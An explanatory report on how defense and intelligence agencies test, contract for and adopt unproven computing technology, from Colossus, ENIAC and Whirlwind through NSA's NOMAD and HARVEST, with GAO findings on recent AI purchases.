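# How Defense and Intelligence Agencies Evaluate and Adopt Unproven Computing Technology, from Early Computers to Frontier AI

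## How agencies buy computing systems that may not work

Defense and intelligence agencies have often paid for computing systems before anyone could show that the systems would do their intended job. The practice goes back at least to the codebreaking machines of the Second World War. Later purchases include quantum annealers (special-purpose quantum machines for optimization problems) and, since 2025, frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time). *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) puts the US Department of Defense's portfolio for AI and autonomy at $13.4 billion in fiscal 2026, including drones as well as software.

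A computing system is unproven if an agency buys it before independent evidence shows that it does the job the agency needs. The technology may not yet work for anybody, or it may work well for other customers but not have been shown to do what this agency needs. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, covers both cases. It counts a technology that a system depends on as critical if the technology is new or if the program uses it "in a new or novel way".

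The Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of 14 weapon systems joined by an information network, relied on technology that did not yet work. Halfway through its development schedule, after five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The Pentagon later cancelled the program. The Army's augmented-reality headset, by contrast, began as a commercial product, which Microsoft adapted for soldiers under an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), hardware and software faults delayed the program, and by April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition.

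The two cases need different checks. Engineers can usually find out in a laboratory whether a new processor runs at all, but an agency buying a working product has to try it with the agency's own data and staff. The US disaster agency FEMA bought a model that assesses damage from aerial images. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that FEMA officials found the model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and that they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images.

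### Who gains and who loses

Users, such as intelligence analysts and soldiers, benefit most directly if a system works and have to live with it if it does not. They rarely hold the contract, which belongs to the program office, the team inside the agency that runs the purchase and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. That office has much to lose if the program is canceled and little incentive to find a reason to cancel it. In *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony on behalf of GAO, Sullivan (2014) told senators that program managers often receive a business case that "can be fatally flawed" and have little choice but to carry it out. Different organizations set requirements, budgets and purchasing plans, so it is hard to hold any one of them accountable for rejecting a flawed program.

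The way programs are funded creates a similar incentive. A private firm that develops a product spends its own funds and earns nothing until the product sells. Francis (2013), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told a House committee that a new Pentagon program can act as revenue, because an agency with more approved programs can justify a larger budget. The agency therefore has reason to test late and estimate optimistically, since both lower the risk that somebody will interrupt the program. Francis and Sullivan were both describing major weapons. Their account probably fits a large computing project with its own budget line better than it fits an office buying software licenses out of general funds.

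A research sponsor, such as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, pays for early work and hopes that another part of government will adopt the result. It can tolerate failure more easily than a program office can, and it does not have to run the system for the next fifteen years. The vendor wants revenue and often a follow-on order. Commercial AI firms have other customers, so the Pentagon cannot assume that they will bid. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at such firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Francis noted that the contractor gains considerable power after the award, and that the customer becomes less likely to walk away as the product nears production.

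Testers and auditors gain nothing from the sale. A tester who reports a fault may delay a system that users want and superiors have promised. Auditors, meaning GAO and the inspectors general (internal but independent investigators at each agency), mostly examine a program after the agency has spent the money, and they can recommend changes but cannot order them. Members of Congress, who approve the funds, care about national defense and about defense spending in their own districts, and they have to vote before the Pentagon reviews the program. In Francis's example, a program that the Pentagon meant to approve in August 2016 had to appear in the budget that went to Congress in February 2015, a year and a half before the review.

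### Readiness levels

The usual measure of a technology's maturity is the technology readiness level. A NASA researcher devised a seven-step version in 1974, and the Pentagon began formal readiness assessments in the 1990s. The scale now has nine steps, which the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* sets out in roughly these terms:

| Level | What the developers have achieved |
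|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application |
| 3 | Proved the concept or its critical function |
| 4 | Validated components in a laboratory |
| 5 | Validated the technology at laboratory scale |
| 6 | Validated a pilot-scale prototype in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a full-scale prototype in a relevant environment |
| 8 | Tested and demonstrated the complete system |
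| 9 | Put the system into operation |

GAO advises agencies to wait for level 6, and preferably level 7, before developing a product around a technology. Its evidence includes a comparison of four products. The Comanche helicopter began with technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101%. The cost of an anti-armor weapon whose data processors were at level 3 grew by 88%. A satellite that started at level 6 and a car that started at level 8 had no cost growth. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and GAO notes that changes in scope and funding also hurt the Comanche.

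The scale is better suited to technologies that do not yet work than to products that already work elsewhere. A commercial language model may deserve a 9 for answering customer complaints even though nobody has tried it on intercepted radio traffic. An AI model's rating may also become inaccurate after purchase because, as Lugo and Davis note, a model's performance can degrade as missions and data change.

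### Contracts and agreements

A contract settles who pays if the work costs more than planned. Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor receives a set sum and bears the risk of overruns. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer bears that risk because it pays the vendor's allowable costs plus a fee. If a vendor agrees to build a machine for $50 million and the work costs $80 million, the vendor on a fixed-price contract loses $30 million or tries to renegotiate. With cost reimbursement, the buyer either finds the extra $30 million or stops with an unfinished machine.

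US rules favor fixed prices. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten main federal contracting rules, officials may reimburse a vendor's costs only when they cannot define the requirement or estimate the cost well enough to fix a price. They may never set the fee as a percentage of cost, which would reward the vendor for spending more. Since an executive order of April 30, 2026, the head of the agency must also approve most Pentagon contracts of $100 million or more that are not fixed-price, although research and development contracts are exempt.

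That exemption lets agencies contract for machines that have not yet been invented. Officials may not, however, buy commercial products on a cost-reimbursement basis. A fixed price protects the buyer from an overrun, but not from the risk that the product matches the order exactly and still does not do the job.

The Pentagon can also buy outside the normal procurement regulations through an other transaction agreement, which it uses mostly for prototypes. Officials and vendors negotiate the terms from scratch, which appeals to firms that do not want to build a special accounting system for one customer. A prototype agreement must meet at least one of four conditions. The easiest to meet is probably the participation of a "nontraditional" defense contractor, a category that includes Microsoft. If the Pentagon chose the vendor competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can order production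 without another competition.

Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon used them in 2025 with four frontier AI companies. Their flexibility weakens oversight. The Pentagon does not know how many of its prototypes led to production. GAO checked 48 contracts that the department had listed as standard production contracts following from prototypes, and only seven were. Program officials seem aware of the trade-off. For ten of 18 weapon systems that began under these agreements, they had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to see the vendor's costs more clearly.

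### Acceptance tests and operational tests

An acceptance test checks a system against criteria that the buyer and vendor agreed on in advance, and the system must pass before the buyer pays or takes delivery. In an operational test, the intended users try the system in realistic conditions. For weapons and military equipment, Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

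A system can pass its acceptance test, which checks whether it meets the terms of the contract, and still fail a test of whether it helps its users. For example, a translation program might reach the agreed accuracy on the agreed sample of documents but be useless to analysts on a night shift who cannot tell which sentences it got wrong.

Both tests need a baseline, the existing method against which the agency compares the new system. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gave up a program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. The program may well have worked, but officials told GAO that the department dropped it because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

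For major US defense programs, Congress has tried to separate operational testing from the sale. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is independent of the officials who buy the systems and can take findings to the defense secretary without anyone's approval. The U.S. Code also bars the vendor's employees from helping conduct the test, unless the Pentagon plans for them to help run the system in combat. Before full-rate production, the director must report to the secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective, according to DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), a handbook from the Pentagon's acquisition school. In June 2026, GAO warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the director's office, as Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported.

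### What the vendor knows, and two ways to be wrong

Tests matter because the vendor usually knows more about the system than the buyer does. The vendor has seen the failed runs and chooses what to demonstrate, while the buyer often lacks people who can ask the right questions. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's 2026 review said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists, and one team at Veterans Affairs struggled even to set criteria for comparing bids.

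An agency has an advantage too, because it knows its own mission and holds data that the vendor may never see. Neither side therefore knows at the outset whether a commercial product will do the job. Federal guidance advises agencies to test AI systems on data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble the data in actual use. The office behind Maven, a Pentagon program that finds possible targets in imagery, gave several AI vendors relatively small contracts and tried their products before committing to larger ones.

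A buyer in this position can err by buying a system that fails or by rejecting one that would have worked. Stricter tests reduce the first error but tend to increase the second. The first is also easier to see afterwards, because a failed purchase leaves invoices, unhappy users and perhaps a hearing in Congress. There is almost no evidence of a mistaken rejection unless a rival buys the system and succeeds with it.

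### An invented example: what a trial is worth

In a hypothetical example, an agency is considering a system that costs $50 million and has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it is worth $100 million more to the agency than the baseline, and if it fails, it is worth nothing. The agency can buy it outright, or first pay $5 million for a trial and buy only if the system passes.

| Choice | Arithmetic, in $ millions | Expected value |
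|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Buy outright | (0.30 × 100) − 50 | −$20 million |
| Hold a perfect trial | (0.30 × 50) − 5 | +$10 million |
| Hold a trial that passes 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones | (0.27 × 50) − (0.14 × 50) − 5 | +$1.5 million |
| Hold a trial that passes 90% of good systems and 30% of bad ones | (0.27 × 50) − (0.21 × 50) − 5 | −$2 million |

In the trial rows, the agency gains $50 million (100 − 50) by buying a system that works and loses $50 million by buying one that fails. A perfect trial leads to a purchase only in the 30% of cases where the system works. Both imperfect trials pass 90% of working systems, or 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 of all cases. The better one also passes 20% of failing systems, or 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 of all cases, and the worse one passes 30%, or 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.

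The two imperfect trials differ only in how often they pass a bad system. If a trial passes more than about 24% of bad systems, the agency would do better to skip it and buy nothing, although even the worse trial is far better than buying without one. In practice an agency can estimate its trial's error rates only roughly, and how accurately depends on the number of cases it runs.

The result also depends heavily on the 30% chance that the system works. If a vendor convinces the program office that the chance is 60%, skipping a perfect trial would still be a mistake, even though the trial starts to look like a delay. Buying outright then appears to be worth (0.60 × 100) − 50 = $10 million, but running the trial first raises the expected value to (0.60 × 50) − 5 = $25 million.

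### A lopsided record

Ideally an agency would estimate a figure like the 30% by counting how often similar purchases had worked. It can't do this reliably because the surviving record overrepresents famous successes, which people proudly wrote up, and scandals, which auditors and legislators investigated. Systems that agencies quietly switched off, or turned down, rightly or wrongly, are mostly missing.

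Recent purchases are not much better documented. In 2026 GAO found that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including those they had abandoned. Veterans Affairs recorded no lessons from the program it dropped, although they could have helped with its other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Secrecy also limits the public record. GAO chose its Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities and examined four in depth.

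Most of the public evidence is also American, largely because GAO, the inspectors general and DOT&E publish so much of what they find. There is less public evidence from Britain, France and NATO, so a lack of reported failures there is weak evidence that their agencies bought more wisely.

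## Why agencies commit money before a machine is proven

The trial in the invented example required money but no time. If the agency instead faces an urgent threat, a working system might be worth $200 million now but only $100 million after a year-long trial. Buying outright for $50 million, with the same 30% chance of success, is worth (0.30 × 200) − 50 = $10 million. Waiting for a perfect trial is worth (0.30 × (100 − 50)) − 5, which is also $10 million. If the delay would reduce the system's value by more than $100 million, the agency should commit before it has proof. The threat makes a working machine more valuable and increases the loss from waiting, without making the machine more likely to work.

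In the 1940s and early 1950s, British and American officials made this kind of choice about the computers Colossus, ENIAC and Whirlwind without any such figures. In each case, well-qualified people doubted that the machine would work or that it was worth the money.

### Colossus

During the Second World War, the German army sent its most important messages by radio teleprinter, using a cipher that the British called Tunny. Twelve wheels inside the machine scrambled each message, and codebreakers at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center, had to work out the wheels' starting positions. Late in 1942 the mathematician William Tutte found a way to do this by counting. To find the starting positions of just the first two wheels, codebreakers had to compare several thousand characters of the message with the wheels' output at each of their 1,271 possible combined positions and count the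 matches. That was far too much work to do routinely by hand.

Max Newman, another mathematician, took charge of mechanizing the method. His first machine, named Heath Robinson after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions, read the message from one loop of paper tape and the wheel pattern from another. Toothed wheels had to keep the two loops in step at high speed, and early tests suggested the tape would not survive. In February 1943 Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office research station in London, proposed producing the wheel pattern electronically, with vacuum tubes. The machine would then need only one tape, which smooth pulleys could drive much faster.

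The first Colossus contained about 1,600 valves, and many engineers thought it would always be breaking down. *Making of Colossus* (Coombs, 1983) recalls a colleague's opinion of valves: "Nasty things. They break." But the Post Office had thousands of valves in its telephone network, and *The Design of Colossus* (Flowers, 1983) explains that they very rarely failed if nobody moved them or switched them off. The doubters were thinking of radio sets, which people switched on and off all the time. Flowers therefore had good evidence about valves before anyone had evidence about the machine itself.

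Historians disagree about whether Bletchley Park then backed Flowers's idea. *Colossus: Its Origins and Originators* (Copeland 2004) relies largely on interviews with Flowers and says he built Colossus on his own initiative, without Bletchley Park's agreement. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley 2020) draws on the wartime files and finds support for his idea. On March 1, 1943, Newman wrote that it was "basically the right sort of approach". He was pleased that the Post Office would work on Flowers's machine and a simpler one at the same time, since the simpler one would be insurance against delays with Flowers's. The military chiefs had already authorized whatever staff and materials the work on Tunny needed, so the popular story that Flowers paid for much of Colossus himself is hard to believe.

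The archival version is probably closer to the truth, because Newman wrote his notes at the time and Flowers gave his interviews decades later. Brian Randell, who wrote the first history of the machine, welcomed the corrections in *Colossus and the lone genius* (2020), an exchange on a historians' mailing list. But the files are incomplete. Haigh and Priestley found no mention of Colossus in Bletchley Park's records from April to October 1943.

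Bletchley Park made a larger early commitment to Heath Robinson, which people trusted more than Colossus. In May 1943, a month before Heath Robinson was assembled, Bletchley ordered 24 similar machines. The Post Office was supposed to deliver the first six by late August, but only two had arrived by November. Colossus was nearly ready by then, partly because the engineers could reuse designs they had developed for the Robinsons.

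According to Flowers's diary, Colossus reached Bletchley Park on January 18, 1944, and finished its first job on February 5. (In his 1983 article he remembered it entering service in December.) Many valves failed in the first weeks, and a report of February 23 described the machine as "in continual repair". But by March 12 it was handling about 15 messages a day, while each Robinson handled one. A year earlier Newman had predicted 50 a day for Colossus and six to eight for a Robinson. Both machines fell well short of his forecast, but Colossus was proportionally further ahead than he had expected. Bletchley Park ordered eight more in May, and ten were running when Germany surrendered.

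Officials could not count on Flowers to be right about valves every time. In the same months, he wrongly argued that Britain's new high-speed bombes, the machines used against the Enigma cipher, would never work with ordinary electrical relays. Gordon Welchman, who oversaw that program, concluded in August 1943 that the case for valves was "very weak indeed". Most of the British high-speed bombes went on to use relays.

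### ENIAC

In 1942 the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland could not calculate firing tables fast enough. Gunners needed a separate table for every combination of weapon and ammunition. The laboratory added staff and ran two differential analyzers, mechanical machines for solving equations, day and night. In August, John Mauchly, who taught at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed an electronic calculator that would do the job much faster, but the laboratory and his own school ignored him.

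The following spring the Army changed its mind and signed a contract within weeks. Kenneth Flamm's *Military Roots*, a chapter of his history *Creating the Computer*, suggests that the Army turned to Mauchly largely because it had lost its first choice. The National Cash Register company had been developing an electronic calculator for the Army until the Navy took over the company's laboratory for codebreaking in late 1942. Flamm infers the connection from the dates in an unpublished interview.

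The country's leading computing experts opposed the project. Many of them worked with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime science agency under Vannevar Bush. Samuel Caldwell, Bush's colleague at MIT, wrote that the reliability of electronic equipment "required great improvement" before anyone could trust it for calculation. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories recommended relays. Both men were among the people best qualified to judge, although neither was neutral, since MIT was building a more advanced analyzer of its own and Stibitz had built several relay calculators.

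The Army officers who backed ENIAC were also unusually well qualified. Lieutenant Colonel Gillon, who obtained the money, had run the laboratory's ballistic computations. Herman Goldstine, who brought him the proposal and supervised the work, had a doctorate in mathematics. Goldstine's teacher had been one of the Army's principal ballistics experts in the First World War, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *ENIAC World Wide Web*. Both men could judge the design themselves and knew what the laboratory needed. They also understood the risk. The U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) records that Gillon expected "formidable opposition" to a machine whose success was highly speculative.

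The contract of June 5, 1943, committed only $61,700, for six months of research and a report. Nine supplements raised the total to $486,804.22, almost eight times as much. Not all of the increase was an overrun, because the first contract did not promise a working machine. The Army could have stopped at any of the nine supplements and lost only what it had already spent. The full cost may have been higher. *Military Roots* puts it at almost $800,000, while *50 Years of Army Computing*, an Army volume edited by Bergin (2000), repeats the lower figure.

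Gillon also kept the design from growing. When the engineers wanted to use mercury delay lines, a new kind of memory that could hold far more numbers, he insisted on the counters they had already tested. He then arranged a separate contract for a second machine, EDVAC, that would use the new memory. His decision saved time, but the university did not dedicate ENIAC until February 1946, and the Army accepted it that July, nearly a year after the war had ended.

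The sceptics were partly right about reliability. ENIAC had about 18,000 tubes, and tube failures caused 90% of its interruptions. Bell Laboratories' wartime relay calculators stayed in service well into the 1950s. As a way to produce firing tables for the Second World War, ENIAC was a failure, and Stibitz's advice looks sensible.

The Army nevertheless ran ENIAC for 80,223 hours before switching it off in October 1955, using it for ballistic tables, atomic energy calculations and weather prediction. This account comes from the Army's own history, which is clearly favorable to the machine, but the long service is hard to dispute. The purchase was worthwhile mainly because the Army still needed firing tables in peacetime and because other scientists brought problems that had played no part in the 1943 decision.

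### Whirlwind

Whirlwind began in 1944 as a flight simulator for the Navy. Jay Forrester, a graduate student at MIT, led the project. The Navy paid $75,000 for a design study and then approved an $875,000 project to build the simulator around an analog computer, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. That computer proved too slow and inflexible. After hearing about ENIAC at a conference in October 1945, Forrester's group decided to build a digital computer instead. By the spring of 1946, the estimated cost of the computer and simulator together had risen to about $2.4 million.

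*Military Roots* describes the quarrel that followed, drawing on Redmond and Smith's standard history, *Project Whirlwind* (1980). In 1948 the project passed to the mathematics branch of the new Office of Naval Research. MIT requested almost $1.5 million for the next fiscal year, roughly 80% of what the office had for all mathematics research. Whirlwind's funding requests were almost five times the projected cost of John von Neumann's computer, then being built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Other mathematicians were competing for the same money, and Forrester's young engineers had no finished machine to show.

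MIT responded by making the project sound bigger. Forrester's group described computers that would control air traffic, aim guns and guide missiles, and estimated that a program to develop them would cost $2 billion over 15 years. The Navy was not persuaded and cut Whirlwind's budget to $1.2 million in fiscal 1949 and $750,000 in fiscal 1950. In 1950 a review panel concluded that the computer lacked a suitable mission, since almost everyone had forgotten the flight simulator.

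The panel's conclusion was reasonable, but the Air Force was already looking for a way to defend the country against bombers. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. A defense system would have to combine reports from many radars quickly enough to direct fighter aircraft, and Forrester's group was building a computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. The Air Force paid about $600,000 of the more than $900,000 spent on Whirlwind in fiscal 1951, and the Navy paid the rest.

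The rescue owed little to new technical evidence. The Navy had been asked to pay for a very expensive research computer, while the Air Force saw a possible defense against atomic attack. MIT also gained from having a second customer. Paying in stages would normally have limited the loss when the Navy made its cuts, but Forrester's group took the project to another part of the military.

### SAGE and the by-product defense

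In 1951 the Air Force commissioned Project Charles, a study at MIT of whether a continental air defense system was feasible. This work led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radars sent their data over telephone lines to large computers, and Air Force crews watched the results on screens and directed fighters toward approaching aircraft. The Whirlwind computer was the prototype, and IBM built the production computers.

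The first SAGE center began operating in 1958, and the Air Force completed the network of more than 20 centers in the early 1960s. Estimates of the total cost usually range from $8 billion to $12 billion in 1964 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that is at least three times what Forrester's group had expected to spend on its entire 15-year program, which covered more than air defense.

By then the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, in August 1957, and SAGE could not stop one. Critics have argued ever since that the system was obsolete before it was finished. This objection is weak against the 1951 decision, made six years before the missile test, but much stronger against the Air Force's spending after 1957. Still, the Soviet Union also had bombers, and it might have been more tempted to use them against a country with no defense. The Air Force kept SAGE running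 until the early 1980s. No attack ever came, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

Defenders of SAGE often reply that its technical by-products justified much of the cost. The best known is magnetic-core memory, which stores data in tiny magnetized rings. Forrester's group developed it for Whirlwind, and it became the standard computer memory for about two decades. SAGE also advanced interactive screens and data transmission over telephone lines, and IBM drew on the experience when it built an airline reservation system. The defenders' general point is sound, since the first commercial computers were, as *Military Roots* notes, copies or adaptations of machines that engineers had developed for the military.

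Core memory justifies the spending on Whirlwind much better than the spending on SAGE. It was running in Whirlwind by 1953, five years before the first SAGE center opened, so the military could have had it without building SAGE. Flamm's figures for Whirlwind from 1946 to mid-1951 add up to about $4.7 million, less than a thousandth of even the lower estimate of SAGE's cost.

Other military computers also produced large benefits cheaply. Von Neumann's machine in Princeton, which the Army and Navy helped to fund, was projected to cost about $650,000. It had wide influence largely because his group published the design openly, which cost very little. Engineers built copies at five other American research centers and as far away as Sweden and Israel, and the design also influenced IBM's early scientific computers.

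Some of SAGE's by-products probably required a system of that size. IBM learned to manufacture large, reliable computers in quantity, and programmers learned to write very large programs that responded to events as they happened. But much of the money went into buildings, radars and communications, from which computer engineers learned less. The by-products should be weighed against what the government could have gained by spending the same money directly on research. In 1948 the Office of Naval Research was funding about 40% of the country's basic research, and its research contracts came to $43 million. SAGE cost more than a hundred times that amount. Its by-products were valuable, but they cannot justify most of the cost, so the case for SAGE must rest mainly on air defense.

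### Do these features predict success?

Colossus, ENIAC and Whirlwind each had a sponsor with an urgent military need, and technically able people inside or close to the sponsoring agency could judge the proposal. The sponsors of ENIAC and Whirlwind also released the money in stages. These three cases alone do not show that agencies should choose unproven machines this way.

Wartime codebreaking offers a test, because several agencies were building machines under similar pressure at the same time. Haigh and Priestley compare Colossus with American projects, drawing on the historian Colin Burke's study for the National Security Agency:

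| Machine | Builder or sponsor | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus | British Post Office | Ten were running by the German surrender |
| Dayton bombes | National Cash Register | The company delivered 121 from mid-1943, and they worked well |
| Madame X | Bell Laboratories | It cost $1 million and accomplished little |
| Freak | US Army codebreakers | They abandoned it after two years because its counters and memory never worked reliably |
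| Amber | US Navy | It processed 800 characters a second against a target of 335,000, and the first one arrived after the war |
| Superscritcher | US Army team | The team finished it too late to be useful |

All of these projects responded to an urgent threat, and most had capable sponsors. Bell Laboratories was at least as strong an engineering organization as the Post Office. Bush, perhaps the most famous computing expert in the country, had his own codebreaking machines built at MIT, and Haigh and Priestley describe the results as a "painful series of fiascos". *Military Roots* gives a much more favorable account of one of them, but it relies on Bush's memoirs. Bush's organization had also opposed ENIAC, which turned out to work, so his record of judging new machines was poor both when he supported them and when his organization opposed them.

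The comparison between Colossus and the Freak is especially useful because both combined paper tape with fast electronic counters. The Army's engineers started first, but the Freak failed. Haigh and Priestley attribute the difference to the Post Office's long practice in building telephone equipment that had to run day and night with little attention. Madame X failed for another reason. Its engineers knew how to build reliable machines, but the British would not share their methods against Enigma during its design, so the Americans had no good way to use the machine. Flowers's team, by contrast, worked closely with Newman's codebreakers throughout.

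These explanations are plausible, but historians developed them after learning which machines had succeeded. They still point to two things an agency can check beforehand: whether the builders have made similar equipment run reliably, and whether they can talk to the people who will use the machine. An urgent threat explains why an agency spends the money, but it doesn't help the agency choose between Colossus and the Freak.

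Releasing money in stages limits the loss if the agency is prepared to stop, as the Army was with the Freak, but it does not make a machine more likely to work either. It can also draw an agency into a project that it would have refused at the full price. In 1944 the Navy was asked to approve only a $75,000 study for a flight simulator, not the multibillion-dollar air defense network that the project eventually led to.

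The early commitments were easier to defend because the agencies kept other machines running. Walter Jacobs, an American codebreaker posted to Bletchley Park, warned that special machines took many months to build and left their users with nothing to use in the meantime. Newman had the Robinsons while he waited for Colossus. The Army kept its differential analyzers going throughout the war, so gunners had their firing tables even though ENIAC arrived too late.

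## Contracts for machines at the limit of engineering

The Army paid for ENIAC in small steps and accepted the rising cost. By the 1950s American agencies were ordering their largest computers from companies, and a contract usually had to name a speed, a price and a delivery date for a machine that nobody had designed yet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which took over American codebreaking in 1952, paid one vendor's costs but received no machine, then turned down a deal from another vendor. One of the two laboratories that designed nuclear weapons accepted a very similar deal.

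### NOMAD

In the mid-1950s, listening posts around the world were sending NSA 37 tons of intercepted material a month, according to a declassified NSA history, and the agency's machines could not sort it all. Codebreakers had anticipated the problem and in 1949 paid a small computer firm to study a system for sorting very large files on magnetic tape. The study led to a plan called NOMAD. *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (Snyder, 1964) describes what happened to the plan.

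Raytheon won the job because it seemed to understand the problem best, though it was not the lowest bidder. It began work in September 1951 under a letter contract, which lets a company start before the two sides have settled the terms. The full contract followed in May 1952 and reimbursed Raytheon's costs and paid it a fixed fee.

The two sides had settled little else. *General and Special-Purpose Computers* (Hogan, 1986), a paper on the lessons of NSA's computing, explains that the buyers specified only performance to avoid discouraging bidders from suggesting new technology. Raytheon had offered a memory of mercury delay lines, then found magnetic cores more attractive but could not decide what to make them of. The codebreakers changed their minds about the instruction format and told Raytheon to drop most of the error checking because the extra parts cost too much. The whole design depended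 on a new tape system that nobody could be confident would work.

The project also had personnel problems. A leading tape expert resigned in February 1953. Raytheon's project manager failed to get a full security clearance, so NSA had difficulty explaining to him why it wanted some features.

An evaluation in 1954 recommended ending the contract because the project was far over budget and behind schedule, and the machine would probably be obsolete by the time it was delivered. NSA canceled it that June, after spending about $3.25 million. Snyder, who had worked on the agency's computers from the start, partly blames NSA. He says the agency awarded the construction contract before enough design work had been done, did not examine the bidders' abilities closely enough, and had too few technical staff to supervise the work.

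The type of contract made those mistakes more expensive. Raytheon could go on comparing memories and circuits while the government paid, so only NSA had a strong reason to stop the work, and it took almost three years to do so. The spending mostly benefited industry. Raytheon's design led directly to the Datamatic 1000, a commercial computer that later became part of Honeywell's line.

### HARVEST

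In the month NOMAD ended, an NSA committee took up a proposal for a general-purpose computer that would control special codebreaking attachments. The following year, IBM approached the agency with Stretch, a research program that it hoped would produce a computer 100 to 200 times as powerful as the best existing machine. IBM had already spent millions of dollars on the research and said it could not afford to build the computer. It offered NSA the first Stretch for a fixed price of $3.5 million.

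NSA's technical staff thought this was a great bargain, but the agency refused it. Its engineers did not believe IBM's fast memory was ready to go into a machine, and they wanted a computer designed for codebreaking. Los Alamos needed very fast arithmetic, whereas NSA needed to take in enormous volumes of data and perform complex logical operations on two streams of it at high speed.

The agency bought studies instead. It paid IBM $821,203 toward the memory, $828,340 for the design of a system called HARVEST and $337,443 for work on a faster tape system, TRACTOR. The total was almost $2 million, more than half of what IBM had asked for a complete Stretch. This time NSA arranged clearances for the company's designers and described its typical problems to them.

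IBM delivered a proposed design in May 1957. A group of 14 programmers and three engineers estimated how long HARVEST would take on 15 representative jobs, and compared most of the results with estimates for other equipment. They expected it to be between two and 200 times as fast as the machines in use. The estimates were rough paper calculations, but as far as Snyder's account shows, NSA had made no such comparison before committing to NOMAD. A second group reviewed IBM's prices, and the agency ordered the machine in April 1958.

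Although NSA had corrected most of its mistakes with NOMAD, HARVEST arrived in January 1962 about 15 months late and 32% over the original cost estimate. Snyder does not name the type of contract. The size of the overrun suggests that NSA paid at least some of it, though part of the increase may have come from extra memory that the agency ordered along the way. In May 1960 IBM gave up on the fast memory, which used magnetic cores with three holes each and which some engineers had distrusted in 1955, because it could not finish the work in time. The replacement took 0.9 microseconds to reach an item instead of 0.5, although overlapping the requests to two banks recovered most of the difference. TRACTOR, which had looked at least as risky, met all its original goals.

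HARVEST was slow to come into productive use after delivery. Walter Jacobs, who had warned at Bletchley Park about the long wait for special machines, helped plan its operation. *Growing Up With Computers at NSA* records the account he gave at a symposium around the machine's tenth anniversary. After about a year and a half, productive work filled some 15% of its running time. Another three and a half years passed before its users could say the effort had been worthwhile. Much of the trouble was in the software, which was also new. IBM's contract for the programming system came to $2,189,000 and ran until November 1963, almost two years after the hardware arrived.

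According to a 1960s efficiency report cited by i360Gov, HARVEST searched more than seven million messages, of about 500 characters each, for any of 7,000 words and phrases. The search took three hours and 50 minutes, a rate of about 500 messages a second. NSA kept the machine in service until 1976. By then, Hogan notes, large commercial computers were faster and more reliable.

Two of NSA's most experienced computer people, Howard Engstrom and Snyder himself, had opposed HARVEST because they thought that the technology was not advanced enough and that the project would take money from a more ambitious program. According to NSA's later history, the machine was very difficult to use and never achieved its designers' goal of running several programs at once. Jacobs argued that it had hastened the next generation of computers and trained many of the agency's future experts. Defenders of SAGE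 also point to such by-products, but the argument is hard to test. HARVEST's fourteen years of service are better evidence that it was worth the money, particularly since the agency had plenty of other computers to choose from.

### Stretch and LARC

IBM wanted a government customer partly to get ahead of its competitors. Ralph Palmer, who led its engineering, recalled in a 1961 memo that the company had been behind them in circuits, and that Stretch "was intended to force IBM by commitment into a lead position". *Timeline of the IBM Stretch/Harvest Era (1956-1961)* quotes the memo and gives the dates of the main contracts. Livermore, the newer of the two weapons laboratories, had turned IBM down in May 1955 and ordered a rival machine, LARC, from Univac. NSA had also refused, which left Los Alamos as the remaining prospective customer.

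In its February 1956 proposal, IBM promised Los Alamos a machine at least 100 times as fast as existing ones, which in practice meant the IBM 704. The Atomic Energy Commission, which funded both laboratories, approved the contract in November, with delivery due in May 1960. The Commission paid about $4.2 million, according to Jack Worlton, a Los Alamos designer interviewed two decades later in Yasaki's *Fastest in Its*.

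The figure of 100 came from multiplying two expected improvements. Erich Bloch, Stretch's engineering manager, explained in 1959 that faster components would provide a factor of ten and a better organization of the machine another ten. Errors in the two estimates would also multiply, so if each improvement had reached only half its target, the machine would have been 25 times as fast as a 704. Harwood Kolsky, who worked on Stretch first for Los Alamos and then for IBM, called the 100 a ballpark figure. He remembered that the transistors switched as quickly as planned, but long wires between the cabinets slowed the machine down.

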